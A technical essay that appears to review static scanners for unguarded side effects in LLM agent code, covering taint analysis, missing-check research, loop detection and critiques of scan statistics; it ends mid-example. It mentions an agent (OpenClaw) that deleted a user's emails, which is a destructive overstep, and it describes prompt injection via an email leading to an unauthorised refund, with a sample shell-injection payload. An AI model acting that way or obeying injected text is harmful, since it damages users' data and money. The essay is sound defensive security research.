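In JavaScript and TypeScript, `exec()` can run a shell command or search text for a pattern. The scanner mistook these searches for shell commands in files that also imported the library for running commands, because it kept only `exec` from a call such as `/^extensions/.exec(path)`. Correcting this removed 17 findings from the scan of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails.

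The scanner also treated `.delete()` as a database deletion if the object's name contained `db`. "Sandbox" contains those letters, so the scanner reported `SANDBOX_BACKEND_FACTORIES.delete()`. The rule now requires either the name `prisma`, after a common database library, or an import of Drizzle, another database library. It could miss a real deletion if a developer gives the Prisma connection a different name and no other pattern covers the call.

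A third pattern matched any function name containing `deploy`, which the scanner treated as publishing software. In Mastra, an agent framework, it flagged `getDeployStatus`, `listDeployments` and `cancelDeploy`. Guarnelli changed the pattern to match only calls named `deploy()`, which removed 39 findings. He checked ten of them by hand and judged them all to be false.

It's debatable whether `cancelDeploy` belongs with `getDeployStatus` and `listDeployments`, because cancelling a deployment probably changes something outside the program, even though it doesn't publish anything. The exact match would also miss `deployToProduction`. *kiff-scan* had a similar problem when it flagged `select_dropdown` because "dropdown" contains "drop". Its fix is less drastic. It now compares whole words within a name and discounts names that begin with words such as `get` or `list`. Applied to Mastra, those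 rules would exclude `getDeployStatus` and `listDeployments` but could still match `cancelDeploy`.

The last false match was `client.messages.create()`, a name that Twilio and Anthropic share. The scanner checks the file's imports and also tries its patterns in a fixed order. It tries patterns for model calls before those for database writes, so it doesn't mistake `client.chat.completions.create()`, a request to a model, for a call that creates a database record.

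When Guarnelli finds a false match, his rule is to correct the catalogue and leave the matching code alone. This keeps each correction small and easy to test. The `exec` mistake was an exception because the scanner extracted names from the syntax tree incorrectly. All four corrections concern effects, so none would help the scanner distinguish a working guard from a useless one.

### Earlier research on missing checks

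Researchers looked for missing checks in operating systems long before LLM agents existed. In 2001, Engler, Chen and colleagues argued in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* that the biggest obstacle to finding bugs was not knowing which rules a program should follow. Linux had millions of lines of code and almost no written rules, so they inferred the rules from the code.

Some code shows what its programmer must have assumed. For example, using a pointer (the address of some data) assumes that it isn't empty, so checking afterwards whether it is empty contradicts that assumption. Either the pointer can never be empty and the check is unnecessary, or the program may crash before reaching the check. A scanner can report the contradiction without knowing which is true.

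The late balance check in `issue_refund` follows the same pattern. The check implies that the amount might be too large, but the program has already paid it on the line above. The version that ignores the check's result is suspicious for a related reason. Engler and colleagues assume that programmers intend their code to do something useful, and a call to `within_balance` does nothing useful if the program discards the result. A scanner could flag both versions without a rule about refunds.

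Other beliefs are only probable. If a program calls `lock` and later `unlock` in 999 cases out of 1,000, the remaining case is probably a mistake. If the two calls occur together once, it may be a coincidence. Engler and colleagues rank possible errors with this formula:

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number that follow it, and p₀ is the expected share, which they usually set at 0.9. A higher z makes an exception more suspicious. Suppose a large company has 50 functions that issue refunds and 49 check the balance first. Then z = (0.98 − 0.9) / √(0.09/50) ≈ 1.9, and the one that doesn't check ranks high. If a small shop has four such functions and three check the balance, z = (0.75 − 0.9) / √(0.09/4) = −1, so the exception ranks low even though it is just as dangerous.

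This method has a more basic problem with agents because it assumes that most code is correct. In Guarnelli's scans, most side effects had no visible guard. A scanner that derived its rules from such code could treat unchecked refunds as normal and the few checked ones as exceptions.

The shop could avoid this by comparing its agent with its older software. Engler and colleagues also compare pieces of code that do the same job, such as different file systems in one operating system, and look for a check that one has and another lacks. The server code behind the shop's refund form and the agent's `issue_refund` both refund customers. If only the form's code checks the balance, the difference is worth reporting, even with only two examples.

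*Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences* (Lu, Pakki and Wu, 2019) develops this kind of comparison into CRIX, a scanner for the Linux kernel. CRIX first identifies which conditions are security checks. It counts an `if` as one only when one branch handles a failure, for example by returning an error, and the other continues normal work. About 70 per cent of the kernel's conditions aren't security checks, because both branches continue normal work.

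CRIX then treats any value that the kernel checks somewhere as potentially important. It traces where the value comes from and where the kernel uses it, and finds other pieces of code that handle the same value in a similar setting. If most of them check the value and one doesn't, CRIX reports that one. It analysed the whole kernel, more than 25 million lines, in about an hour. Lu and colleagues examined the 804 highest-ranked reports by hand and confirmed 278 new bugs, or about 35 per cent. Kernel maintainers had accepted 151 of their patches by publication.

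The diplomat pattern of an `if` that raises an error resembles CRIX's definition of a security check, but CRIX also records which value the check is about. The difference would matter in the shop if `issue_refund` contained only this check:

```python
if order_id not in ORDERS:
    raise Refused
```

The check runs on every path before the refund and can stop it. A search for any `if` that raises an error would count it as a guard, and so would a path-aware search with the same loose definition. But the check tests the order number, so it wouldn't stop a refund for the wrong amount.

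CRIX also has to handle calls that don't name the function they run, like the one in the shop's dispatcher. In one example from the kernel, matching the number and types of the arguments left 20 candidate functions. CRIX narrowed them to the correct two by also tracking which kind of data structure each function had been stored in. An ordinary Python table of tools provides less type information for this kind of matching, since Python doesn't require programmers to declare types.

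Other kernel research focuses on particular kinds of check. *PeX* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2019) looked for errors in permission checks, the kernel's closest counterpart to per-call authorization. It reported 36 new errors, 14 of which kernel developers confirmed.

A check can also become outdated within a single function. Wang, Lu and Yew (2018), in *Check It Again*, searched Linux for values that the program changes after checking them and doesn't check again. Their scanner reported thousands of possible cases, and they confirmed 19 new bugs. The shop would have this fault if it added the cost of return postage after the balance check:

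```python
if not within_balance(order, amount):
    raise Refused
amount = amount + 5
return payments.refund(order_id, amount, destination)
```

A 40-dollar refund passes the check, but the customer receives 45 dollars. Every path to the payment goes through the guard, so even the arrow test would classify this version as guarded. To find the mistake, a scanner has to track the amount as well as the order of the statements.

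## Tracing data, hidden effects and loops

Taint analysis can track values such as the refund amount through a program. Some other analyses list everything a tool can change, including effects missing from its description, and others look for tool calls that can repeat without limit.

### Sources, sinks and sanitizers

Taint analysis checks whether untrusted data can reach a dangerous operation. A source is where untrusted data enters the program, a sink is an operation that could do harm with it, and a sanitizer is code that makes it safe for the sink. A scanner puts a label, or taint, on every value that comes from a source and copies the label to anything computed from that value. If a labelled value reaches a sink without passing through a sanitizer, the scanner reports it. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers have studied the technique since the 1970s.

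In a web application, a typical source is a form field and a typical sink is a database query. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) points out that LLMs may become a new source of untrusted input for existing sinks in software. In an agent, that input arrives as the arguments of a tool call.

Suppose the shop adds a tool that checks on a parcel by running a command-line program called `track`. Here are three ways to write it:

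```python
def parcel_status_a(number):
    return subprocess.run("track " + number, shell=True)

def parcel_status_b(number):
    number = "1001"
    return subprocess.run("track " + number, shell=True)

def parcel_status_c(number):
    if number not in KNOWN_PARCELS:
        raise Refused
    return subprocess.run("track " + number, shell=True)
```

If the model supplies `1001; rm -rf orders` as the number, version A looks up a parcel and then deletes the `orders` folder. Version B replaces whatever the model supplied with a constant, so it is harmless but useless. Version C rejects any number that isn't on the shop's list. A scanner that only matches calls against a catalogue finds the same shell command in all three. A taint scanner finds a route from the model's argument to the shell in A and C but not in B. If it recognises the list as a check, it can also distinguish C from A.

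*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) uses a similar trio to introduce AgentSecGraph, a scanner that records this kind of context for every sensitive operation. It found 23,866 such operations in 67 open-source agent projects. It traced data from a source to 41 per cent of them and found a possible guard for 13 per cent. It traced data to 84 per cent of file writes but only 2 per cent of browser actions, and Cui cautions that such differences partly reflect the scanner. A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that the model can't influence an operation.

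A trace doesn't prove that there is a vulnerability. Of the 22 sensitive behaviours Cui reproduced in controlled tests, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was still awaiting disclosure. The other 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or limits on how people use the software. Cui chose these cases for testing, so they don't show how common vulnerabilities are in general, and the preprint hasn't been peer reviewed.

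Taint analysis is less informative about refunds. It finds that all three of the model's arguments reach `payments.refund`, but the shop built the tool to work that way. The danger is that the refund amount is wrong, not that part of it becomes a new command, as can happen with tainted text in a shell command. A sanitizer can't remove that danger, because whether 400 dollars is the right refund depends on the order.

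Even if the shop configured the scanner to treat `within_balance` as a sanitizer for the amount, an ordinary taint analysis would miss the return-postage mistake. The check removes the taint from `amount`, and the next line adds 5 dollars, a constant in the shop's own code, so the total stays untainted and the scanner doesn't report the 45-dollar refund. To catch the mistake, the scanner would have to remove the taint only from the exact value that the code checked and restore it when the value changes.

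Lookups raise a similar problem. If the shop takes the destination from the order record, the card number comes from trusted data, but the model still chose the order. A scanner that carries taint through the lookup will flag this design even though it is much safer than the original, while a scanner that doesn't will miss the case in which the model picks another customer's order.

### Agent Audit

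Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, describe an open-source scanner for Python agents that applies taint analysis to tools. It has four stages:

1. Mark the sources. These include a function's parameters, a model's reply from a call such as `chain.invoke()`, and data from web requests.
2. Use the syntax tree to build a graph of how values move from one variable to another.
3. Look for sanitizers.
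4. Search the graph for a route from a source to a sink such as `eval()`, which runs text as Python code, `subprocess.run()` or `cursor.execute()`, which runs a database query.

It makes sense to treat every parameter of a tool as untrusted, because the model fills them in. The parameters of other functions may come from trusted code. Agent Audit therefore gives a finding inside a tool a starting confidence of 0.90, and a finding in an ordinary function 0.55. It recognises tools by 12 patterns, mostly decorators. The shop registers its tools in a plain table, so findings in them would probably start at 0.55.

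The confidence determines what the developer gets to see:

| Confidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.92 or more | Block: fix immediately |
| 0.60 to 0.92 | Warning |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | Information |
| Below 0.30 | Suppressed as a likely false positive |

If version A of the parcel tool had a recognised decorator, the finding would start with a confidence score of 0.90 and produce a warning. A recognised sanitizer would multiply that score by 0.20, reducing it to 0.18, and the scanner would suppress the finding. Agent Audit also adjusts scores for other reasons, such as test files, so a real score could differ. The developers set the thresholds by experiment, and a score of 0.90 doesn't mean a 90 per cent chance of a real flaw.

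One of the recognised sanitizers is `isinstance()`, Python's standard way to test a value's type. If the parcel tool uses it to accept only whole numbers, nobody can slip `rm -rf orders` into the command. But checking that the value is text gives no protection, since the harmful command is text too. The published rule mentions only the call to `isinstance()`, not which type the code tests for.

Now suppose the shop adds a decorator and type checks to its refund tool, and someone extends Agent Audit's list of sinks to include `payments.refund`:

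```python
@tool
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination):
    if not (isinstance(order_id, str) and isinstance(amount, float)
            and isinstance(destination, str)):
        raise Refused
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, destination)
```

These checks still let through the $4,000 refund to `acct_9931`, but they lower the finding's score from 0.90 to 0.18, so the developer no longer sees the finding.

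The other sanitizers that the paper names also keep data from acting as code, but they don't check whether a call is allowed, as a guard must. `shlex.quote()` stops an argument from becoming a second shell command, and a parameterised query stops an order number from changing what a database query does, but neither checks whether the agent may delete order 1002.

Agent Audit also doesn't follow data from one function to another. If the parcel tool passed its number to a helper that ran the command, Agent Audit would treat the helper's parameter as a source. By the published rules, the finding would start at 0.55 instead of 0.90, and a sanitizer in the tool wouldn't affect it.

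Zhang, Nian and Zhao built a benchmark of 22 code samples with 42 known flaws to test the scanner. They compared the scanner with two widely used ones, Semgrep and Bandit, which weren't designed for agents.

| Scanner | Flaws found | Flaws missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 |

Agent Audit's recall is 40/42, or 95 per cent, and its precision is 40/46, or 87 per cent. Bandit's figures add up to 37 flaws instead of 42, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Bandit's reported recall of 29.7 per cent is 11/37, but out of 42 it would be 26.2 per cent, which doesn't change the ranking.

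The same people built the scanner and the benchmark, and the mix of flaws explains much of the gap between Agent Audit and Semgrep. Ten of the 42 flaws are faults in MCP configuration files, and Semgrep found none of them. Twelve are exposed passwords or keys, and it found one. If those groups don't overlap, Semgrep found 9 of the other 20 flaws and Agent Audit found 19, which is still a clear lead, but about twice as many rather than four times. The samples described in the paper include poisoned tool descriptions and calculators that run code, but no well-formed payment to the wrong account, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how well the scanner would handle refunds.

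LLMSafe, another open-source scanner, also traces user input and model output into shell commands, database queries and tool calls. Its developers publish a test set covering 18 kinds of signal, but they say it is for catching mistakes in new versions of the scanner and doesn't measure a detection rate.

### Links through the model

Suppose the shop gives its agent a fourth tool, `read_email`. An attacker's email could now lead to a refund, but the program contains no line like `issue_refund(read_email(...))`. The email can influence the refund only through the model. A scanner that follows values through the code can't trace that connection, because the code doesn't determine what the model will write.

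Analysts therefore have to assume the link. *How I Built a Static Analyzer for Prompt Injection* (Krishnegowda, 2026) describes a scanner called agentic-guard that treats the model as an untrusted connection from every tool to every other tool. If an agent has one tool that reads outside text and another that takes a privileged action, the scanner reports the pair unless a person has to approve the action. It treats approval as the sanitizer. To resolve a report, the developer can add an approval step or split the agent into two that don't share a conversation.

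The rule needs little information, which is both an advantage and a weakness. agentic-guard classifies tools by their names and descriptions and doesn't read their code, so it would miss a tool called `process()` that sends email, as Krishnegowda acknowledges. It recognises only human approval as a safeguard, so it would report the shop's agent even if `issue_refund` checked the balance and fixed the destination. The number of assumed links also grows quickly, so an agent with three reading tools and four privileged ones has 3 × 4 = 12 of them. Krishnegowda inspected results from nine projects but hasn't yet measured precision or recall.

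In their study of locally run agents, Zhang and colleagues call for taint analysis that follows data between prompts, models and tools. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a graph of the connections between an agent's prompts, models, tools and memory, including those that frameworks create implicitly. The scanner built on this graph flagged 238 routes from prompts to tools as risky.

*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the code of each tool and the links between tools. In its example, a news tool stores its access token in a dictionary that other tools can use, and a second tool sends the whole dictionary to a server that stores the user's preferences. Each tool looks harmless alone, but together they send the token to a server that doesn't need it. ACaM records which tools write to and read from each shared variable or file, so a secret that the news tool puts in the dictionary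 is still labeled as a secret when the second tool reads it.

The scanner keeps separate labels for secrets that might leak out and untrusted text that might get in. On a single scale from public to secret, text from a stranger's email would count as public, so mixing it with a secret would produce a value marked "secret" and lose the fact that a stranger wrote part of it.

ACaM's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Once any tool puts tainted data into the model's conversation, ACaM assumes that every tool the model can call may read it. The scanner records sanitizers but keeps the label on data that passes through them, because whether data is safe depends on where it goes next. This rule would prevent a pointless `isinstance()` check from hiding a finding, as can happen in Agent Audit, but it would also leave the finding in place when the code has a good sanitizer.

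The results show the drawback of assuming so many links. In 43 open-source agents, ACaM found 1,920 routes that passed a review step, and 1,692 of them, or 88 per cent, were ways for outside text to reach the model. Santra and colleagues concede that this exposure exists by design in any agent that reads outside text, since a prompt has no firm boundary between data and instructions. Such a finding would show the shop that `read_email` lets in outside text, which it could have guessed, but not whether the refund tool would block a refund prompted by that text.

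Scanners do poorly without a link between the model's input and output, and a crude link can make them worse. The researchers made 14 test cases by hiding leaks in copies of real agents, then scored how completely each scanner reconstructed the leak's route. Pysa, an existing taint scanner for Python, scored 0.34 out of 1. When they gave it a stand-in for the model that simply passed taint from input to output, its score fell to 0.23 because the extra links added noise. ACaM scored 0.98, but its developers designed both the leaks and the scoring.

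*Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes tracking taint while the agent runs. Each piece of text would carry a record of its origin, and the program would check that record before a tool call. Nobody has tested the design yet, and it could catch a violation only when one occurs. Like a scanner, it also couldn't trace data through the model. After the model has read an email and written a refund request, the program can't determine which parts of the request came from the email, so it would have to treat the whole request as untrusted.

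### Effects that a description leaves out

All these methods depend on knowing what a tool does, and its description may be wrong. Santra and colleagues cite studies in which the description and the code of MCP tools disagreed in 10 to 13 per cent of cases. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool called `write_file`. Its description mentions only writing content to a file, but the code first sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. This may not matter for an open-source project, but a company working on secret code might not want any information about its files sent outside the company.

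Their prototype finds such effects by analysing the code. The researchers first mark the functions in standard libraries that write files, open network connections and so on. The analyser then starts at a tool's entry point and follows the data, including through helper functions, to every marked function it can reach. It produces a synopsis for each tool, a short list of the tool's effects and the arguments that influence them. In the synopsis for `write_file`, the path and the content affect a file, and the content also affects the network.

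The application running the agent compares the synopsis with a policy before each call. A policy might allow file writes in the project folder and forbid network traffic while the user works on secret code. The synopsis is enough to enforce the network rule, but enforcing the file rule also requires checking the path in each call.

The researchers' solution is to wrap each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual path when the tool runs. The tool's developer has to add these sandboxes but isn't trusted, so a second pass of the analysis verifies that no effect happens outside a sandbox and that no code in the tool can alter the sandbox's settings. If either check fails, the application refuses the call unless the policy explicitly allows the unprotected effect.

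This avoids much of the difficulty of recognising guards, because the scanner looks for one known wrapper instead of judging whether an unfamiliar `if` statement is a good check. The shop could put its balance check in such a wrapper around `payments.refund`. People would review the wrapper once, and the analysis would report any tool that called the payment library directly.

The team compared the prototype with other protections in three scenarios. They recorded sessions between small Claude models and a server of programming tools, then replayed them under each protection. Every scenario had a version in which the agent did what the user wanted and a harmful version:

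- Settings: the agent saves a key in the project's `.env` file and adds instructions to the user's `.bashrc` file. In the harmful version, it guesses the wrong folder for the key.
- Metrics: the user works on public and secret code with the same tools. In the harmful version, `write_file` sends its hidden metrics while the code is secret.
- Publishing: the agent copies a `.env` file into a project and publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key.

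| Protection | Settings | Metrics | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed both versions | Allowed both | Allowed both |
| One sandbox around the whole server | Blocked both | Allowed both | Allowed both |
| Static analysis alone | Blocked both | Blocked only the harmful one | Blocked only the harmful one |
| Static analysis and small sandboxes | Blocked only the harmful one | Blocked only the harmful one | Blocked only the harmful one |

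Static analysis alone wrongly blocked the intended writes in the settings scenario because it couldn't guarantee that they would go only to permitted files. In the harmful publishing case, it blocked every shell command after the secret key appeared, whereas the full prototype could hide the `.env` file and publish the rest of the project.

Six recorded sessions are enough for a demonstration but too few to measure reliability. The researchers added the hidden metrics themselves and assumed someone had already written a correct policy for each prompt. The prototype also works only on tools written in Rust, whose strict types make effects easier to identify. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript. In any language, the analysis can't trace effects inside shell commands, databases or other companies' web services, so it couldn't follow a payment beyond the request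 to the payment company.

### Loops without a limit

A check on each refund may not be enough if the agent can keep asking for more. The loop around the shop's model could look like this:

```python
reply = ask_model(messages)
while reply.tool_calls:
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        messages.append(dispatch(call))
    reply = ask_model(messages)
```

The program ends the loop only when the model stops requesting tools. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this an infinite agentic loop, a cycle that can repeatedly trigger costly actions or add to the agent's stored data with no effective limit. Such a loop may well end in practice, but the code does not guarantee that it will.

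Their scanner, IAL-Scan, looks for these loops in five steps:

1. Collect the relevant facts from the code, including model calls, tool calls, growing message histories, exits and limits.
2. Add connections that exist only through a framework. In LangGraph, for example, a developer declares which step may follow which, and the code may contain no `while` at all.
3. Build a graph and find groups of steps in which every step can lead back to every other. The program can go round such a group repeatedly.
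4. Discard harmless cycles, such as code that reads search results page by page, and keep those that an agent can enter and that cost something to repeat.
5. Identify what decides whether the cycle continues, and check whether a limit covers it.

The last step is similar to deciding whether a guard covers every path to a refund, because a limit near a loop doesn't necessarily apply to it. In Bisheng, an open-source project, IAL-Scan found a loop that calls a model and runs again whenever the model asks for a web search. Each round adds to the message history, so the next call costs more. A `break` in the code exits only an inner loop over the individual tool calls, so the outer loop continues. The outer loop has its own exit, but it depends on the model's output, so the scanner doesn't count it as a limit.

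The shop could add a limit of ten replies per conversation. That would make the loop end, which is what IAL-Scan checks for, but it wouldn't limit refunds to ten. If each reply contained 20 refund requests, the agent could still make 200 requests. The shop needs a separate limit on the number or total value of refunds.

The researchers ran the scanner on 6,549 Python projects built with eight agent frameworks, totalling 33.4 million lines of code. The static analysis produced 340 candidates. A language model, GPT-5.5, then reviewed the code around ambiguous candidates and could only remove them, which left 74 findings. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently, and the team confirmed 68 in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9 per cent. The six false alarms involved real limits that were hard to find in the code, such as a framework's default of three rounds.

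Most of that precision comes from the language model. Without it, the same 68 loops would be among 340 reports, a precision of 20 per cent. The check for a covering limit removed only 25 of the static analysis's 365 candidates. The model's review varied from run to run. Three runs on the same 340 candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops, and the headline result comes from the first.

IAL-Scan's recall is harder to judge. The researchers examined the extra reports that two other methods produced for the 264 projects containing candidates, and confirmed seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. It therefore found 68 of at least 75 loops, a recall of at most 91 per cent. The researchers didn't check the other 6,285 projects in the same way, so the true figure could be much lower.

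The study is good evidence that loops without limits exist in real agents, but most of the likely damage is a higher bill for the operator. Hou and colleagues list runaway model costs and overloading of the model as impacts for 65 of the 68 loops. Five loops could use up an outside service's request allowance. They also mention possible repeated side effects, but don't report a loop that repeated a payment.

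### Scanners that use language models

A language model can help with questions you can't answer from the structure of the code. In an example from Santra and colleagues, a condition that tests `user.role` and one that tests `user.lang` look alike in a syntax tree, but only the first is likely to control who may do what. ACaM uses a model to make such judgements, but the model can't overrule anything static analysis has established.

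On 24 agents that the researchers labelled by hand, this combination scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Static analysis alone scored 0.93, and the best model-only methods averaged 0.81. Scanning an agent with the combination took about a minute on average and cost 77 cents.

Other scanners rely mostly on models. Help Net Security's *AgentGG* describes an open-source scanner in which AI agents read the code, follow imports and try to confirm each problem before reporting it. The scanner's lead maintainer, Philip Garabandic, claims it finds more bugs than comparable tools, with 10 to 20 per cent fewer false positives. The article includes no test data or independent check of that claim.

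The closest thing to an outside evaluation of model-only scanning comes from researchers with competing tools. Hou and colleagues asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to look for loops in the 264 projects. Its 140 reports included 50 of the 68 confirmed loops, but it timed out or failed in 75 projects. A simpler method, which gave a model one file at a time, produced 183 reports that included 23 of the confirmed loops. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because it had already found all 68 loops, and the three-minute limit per project probably reduced the number Codex found. In the planted-leak test, models usually identified the secret and where it left the program, but 40 per cent of the time they failed to give the full chain of functions connecting the two, compared with 7 per cent for ACaM.

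Language models may be more useful for spotting missing authorization. In one customer-facing agent, ACaM found that a check on the customer's identity was optional. The scanner's fixed list of properties didn't reveal this flaw, but an extra property that a language model proposed after reading the agent's code did. The researchers then tried to retrieve other customers' records from a local copy and succeeded in two of four attempts.

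## What scans have found and how far to trust the counts

Two scans by Guarnelli found no visible guard on most functions with side effects in open-source agent projects. In March 2026 he reported a scan of 16 Python projects in which 76 per cent of these functions had no check. In June he scanned three TypeScript codebases and found none on 83 per cent, or 553 of 669 functions. He used his own scanners for both. The *diplomat-agent* project page promotes a runtime guard and a hosted service for the problems that a scan finds.

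The June scans used fixed versions of public code, so anyone can repeat them to confirm the counts. Each count is the number of functions that contain a recognised action and no recognised check. It doesn't measure how often a model can cause a payment, email or deletion that nothing will stop, which is what a shop's developer wants to know.

### The figures by project

Guarnelli's March post gives separate counts for four of the 16 projects. The project page for version 0.5.0 of the scanner has newer counts for those four and for AutoGPT, another agent application. This version follows some calls into other functions, so it can detect guards that the first scan missed.

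| Project | Type | Functions with side effects, March | No guard, March | Functions with side effects, v0.5.0 | No guard, v0.5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | Application | 452 | 345 (76%) | 753 | 435 (58%) |
| Dify | Platform | 1,009 | 759 (75%) | 1,361 | 967 (71%) |
| PraisonAI | Framework | 1,028 | 911 (89%) | 1,281 | 1,106 (86%) |
| CrewAI | Framework | 348 | 273 (78%) | 425 | 317 (75%) |
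| AutoGPT | Application | – | – | 668 | 469 (70%) |

In the newer version, the share across all 16 projects is about 71 per cent of 6,529 functions. The 76 per cent figure appears on the page for version 0.2.0. According to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, that version came out on 25 March 2026 and version 0.4.0 on 14 April. Anyone who quotes 76 per cent is therefore using a figure that its author has since revised.

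In Skyvern, which automates a web browser, the share of functions without a guard fell from 76 to 58 per cent, but their number rose from 345 to 435. The share fell because the scanner now counts 301 more functions, and most of the increase is in functions with some kind of guard. The drop therefore doesn't measure how many guards sit in helper functions. Skyvern may have grown, or the new version of the scanner may recognise more actions, and the published figures don't separate these causes from the effect of following calls into helper functions.

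The five large projects in the table also dominate the average, because they supply 4,488 of the 6,529 functions, or 69 per cent. A check in one project's shared middleware could guard hundreds of functions, but the scanner's count might not change.

In March Guarnelli argued that applications were no better guarded than frameworks, citing Skyvern and Dify. The revised figures weaken that argument. About 62 per cent of the 2,943 functions in nine applications have no guard, which implies about 78 per cent in the other seven projects. Dify seems to be among those seven, because Dify, Skyvern and AutoGPT together have 1,871 unguarded functions. That would be 64 per cent of 2,943, more than the total for all nine applications.

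The June scan covered OpenClaw, the agent framework Mastra, and OpenAI's Agents SDK for JavaScript, which Guarnelli split into the framework and its examples.

| Code | Files | Functions with side effects | No checks | Some checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 7,874 | 419 | 332 (79%) | 87 |
| Mastra | 2,777 | 185 | 162 (88%) | 23 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, framework | 426 | 33 | 31 (94%) | 2 |
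| OpenAI Agents SDK, examples | 302 | 32 | 28 (88%) | 4 |
| Total | 11,379 | 669 | 553 (83%) | 116 |

The scanner also tags its findings with codes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. It tagged 576 of the 669 functions as having a side effect with no authorization check. The other 93, or 14 per cent, had code nearby that looked like authorization. For a shop, this figure is more useful than the 83 per cent with no checks, because a function with only a retry limit isn't counted in that group but can still pay the wrong person.

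### Functions that no model can request

Both headlines refer to tool calls, but the scanners search every function, whether or not a model can request it. Dify, for example, has a web interface where people manage their accounts and applications, so people's clicks probably trigger many of its database writes. Mastra's deployer package helps developers publish their own software, and a model may have no way to run that package.

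The unguarded share among functions the model can reach could be much lower or higher than the share the scan reports for all functions with side effects. Suppose a project has 100 functions with side effects, 76 of them unguarded, and the model can reach 30 of the 100. The scan would report 76 per cent whether 12 of those 30 are unguarded (40 per cent) or 28 are (93 per cent).

Guarnelli describes the output as an inventory of places to look. The extra functions do little harm for that purpose, because a developer who knows the project can dismiss the ones that no model can request. But the percentage is misleading when someone quotes it as the share of an agent's actions that are unprotected, which is how the title of the March post makes it sound.

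The scanners also miss some real guards and accept some useless checks. Nobody has measured which error is larger, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 71 per cent.

### What the false-positive rates cover

Guarnelli estimates the March scan's false-positive rate at roughly 15 to 20 per cent, based on a manual review. Most of the errors were generic `.save()` calls that the scanner classified as database writes, although they saved settings or files. Some of these are arguably still side effects, since a saved settings file would survive a crash. The rate concerns whether the scanner correctly identified what a function does. The errors he describes don't include functions that a model can't reach, or guards elsewhere.

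Wrongly counting functions that have no side effect changes the share without a guard only slightly. If the scanner reports 100 functions, 76 of them without a guard, and a fifth of those 76 turn out to have no side effect, removing them leaves 85 functions. About 61 of these have no guard, so the share falls from 76 to 72 per cent. Functions the model cannot call could change the figure far more, but the rate does not include them.

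According to an estimate on the project page for version 0.2.0 of *diplomat-agent*, about 22 per cent of matches on payment patterns are false positives, because a method with "refund" or "charge" in its name may only do internal bookkeeping.

For the TypeScript scanner, Guarnelli reports a false-positive rate of 30 per cent in a sample from OpenClaw before he corrected the catalogue. He doesn't give a rate for the corrected version, but his other numbers allow a rough estimate. The corrections apparently reduced the OpenClaw findings from 471 to 419. If 30 per cent of the original findings, or about 141, were false, removing 52 would leave about 89 false findings among 419, or 21 per cent. This assumes that the sample was representative and that every removed finding was false. The real rate could be lower if he measured the 30 per cent before an earlier round of fixes.

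### Why OpenAI's framework code reaches 94 per cent

In OpenAI's framework code, 94 per cent of functions with side effects lack a check, the highest share in either scan. But the code contains only 33 such functions, and if two more of them had a check, the share would fall to 88 per cent, the same as in OpenAI's examples.

Guarnelli considers this the most deliberately built code in the set and attributes the figure to guards outside the functions he scans. OpenAI's approval setting fits his explanation, because the framework pauses the call before the tool's function starts, and his scanner can easily miss a check there.

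Guarnelli didn't scan the code that determines whether a shop has turned approval on, so the 94 per cent is little evidence about applications built on the SDK.

### Payments and emails

The June post begins with 669 functions that can do things such as charge a card, but its table of side effects has no row for payments. It also has none for emails, messages or database writes, although the scanner has a category for each. The largest rows are for running other programs or shells (486), deleting files (214), publishing (124) and handing work to another agent (120). One function can appear in several rows.

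The scanner presumably found no payments in these projects, either because they contain none or because they make payments through functions that the catalogue doesn't recognise. The second explanation is plausible because the table has only three entries for calls to a model, across three projects that exist to run models. Either way, the 83 per cent mostly covers shell commands and files, so it is hardly evidence about refunds.

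The March post does include payments and emails in its search, and it makes a stronger claim: "the more dangerous the action, the less likely it has guards." If true, this would matter a great deal to a shop. The version 0.2.0 project page has the closest thing to supporting data, a count of unguarded functions for six kinds of action:

| Action | Functions without a guard |
|---|---|
| Database writes | 3,260 |
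| Database deletions | 1,305 |
| Web requests that write | 968 |
| Shell commands and other code execution | 697 |
| Model calls | 464 |
| Emails | 250 |

The table doesn't give the total number of functions of each kind, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. If the projects had 260 functions that send email, the 250 without a guard would be 96 per cent of them, but if they had 1,000, it would be 25 per cent. Database writes may lead the list because programs often write to databases. Payments are missing here too. The six rows add up to 6,944, more than the 6,529 functions that the later version found in total, so the rows probably overlap.

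To test the claim, Guarnelli would have to rank the actions by danger before looking at the results, then report how many functions of each kind have a guard and how many don't. The June tags mark 465 functions as high-stakes with no confirmation step, but the post also omits the number of high-stakes functions that had one.

### How ClawAudit looks for missing guards

A test against known flaws can show how many a scanner misses, which Guarnelli's counts can't. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the developers of Agent Audit, ran such a test in June 2026. Their scanner, ClawAudit, examines the program around the model in agents that run on a person's own computer. It adds 47 rules to Semgrep, which compares code with patterns, and 30 to CodeQL, which turns a program into a database that people can query.

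Many of the rules look for a dangerous operation in a function that contains no matching guard. One CodeQL rule covers `path.join`, which combines a folder and a file name into one path. A file name that comes from outside may contain `..`, which leads out of the folder. The rule reports the call if the argument has a suspicious name, such as `filename` or `requested`, and the function calls none of eight checking functions, including `startsWith` and `realpath`.

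The following function reads a user's notes:

```javascript
function readNote(filename) {
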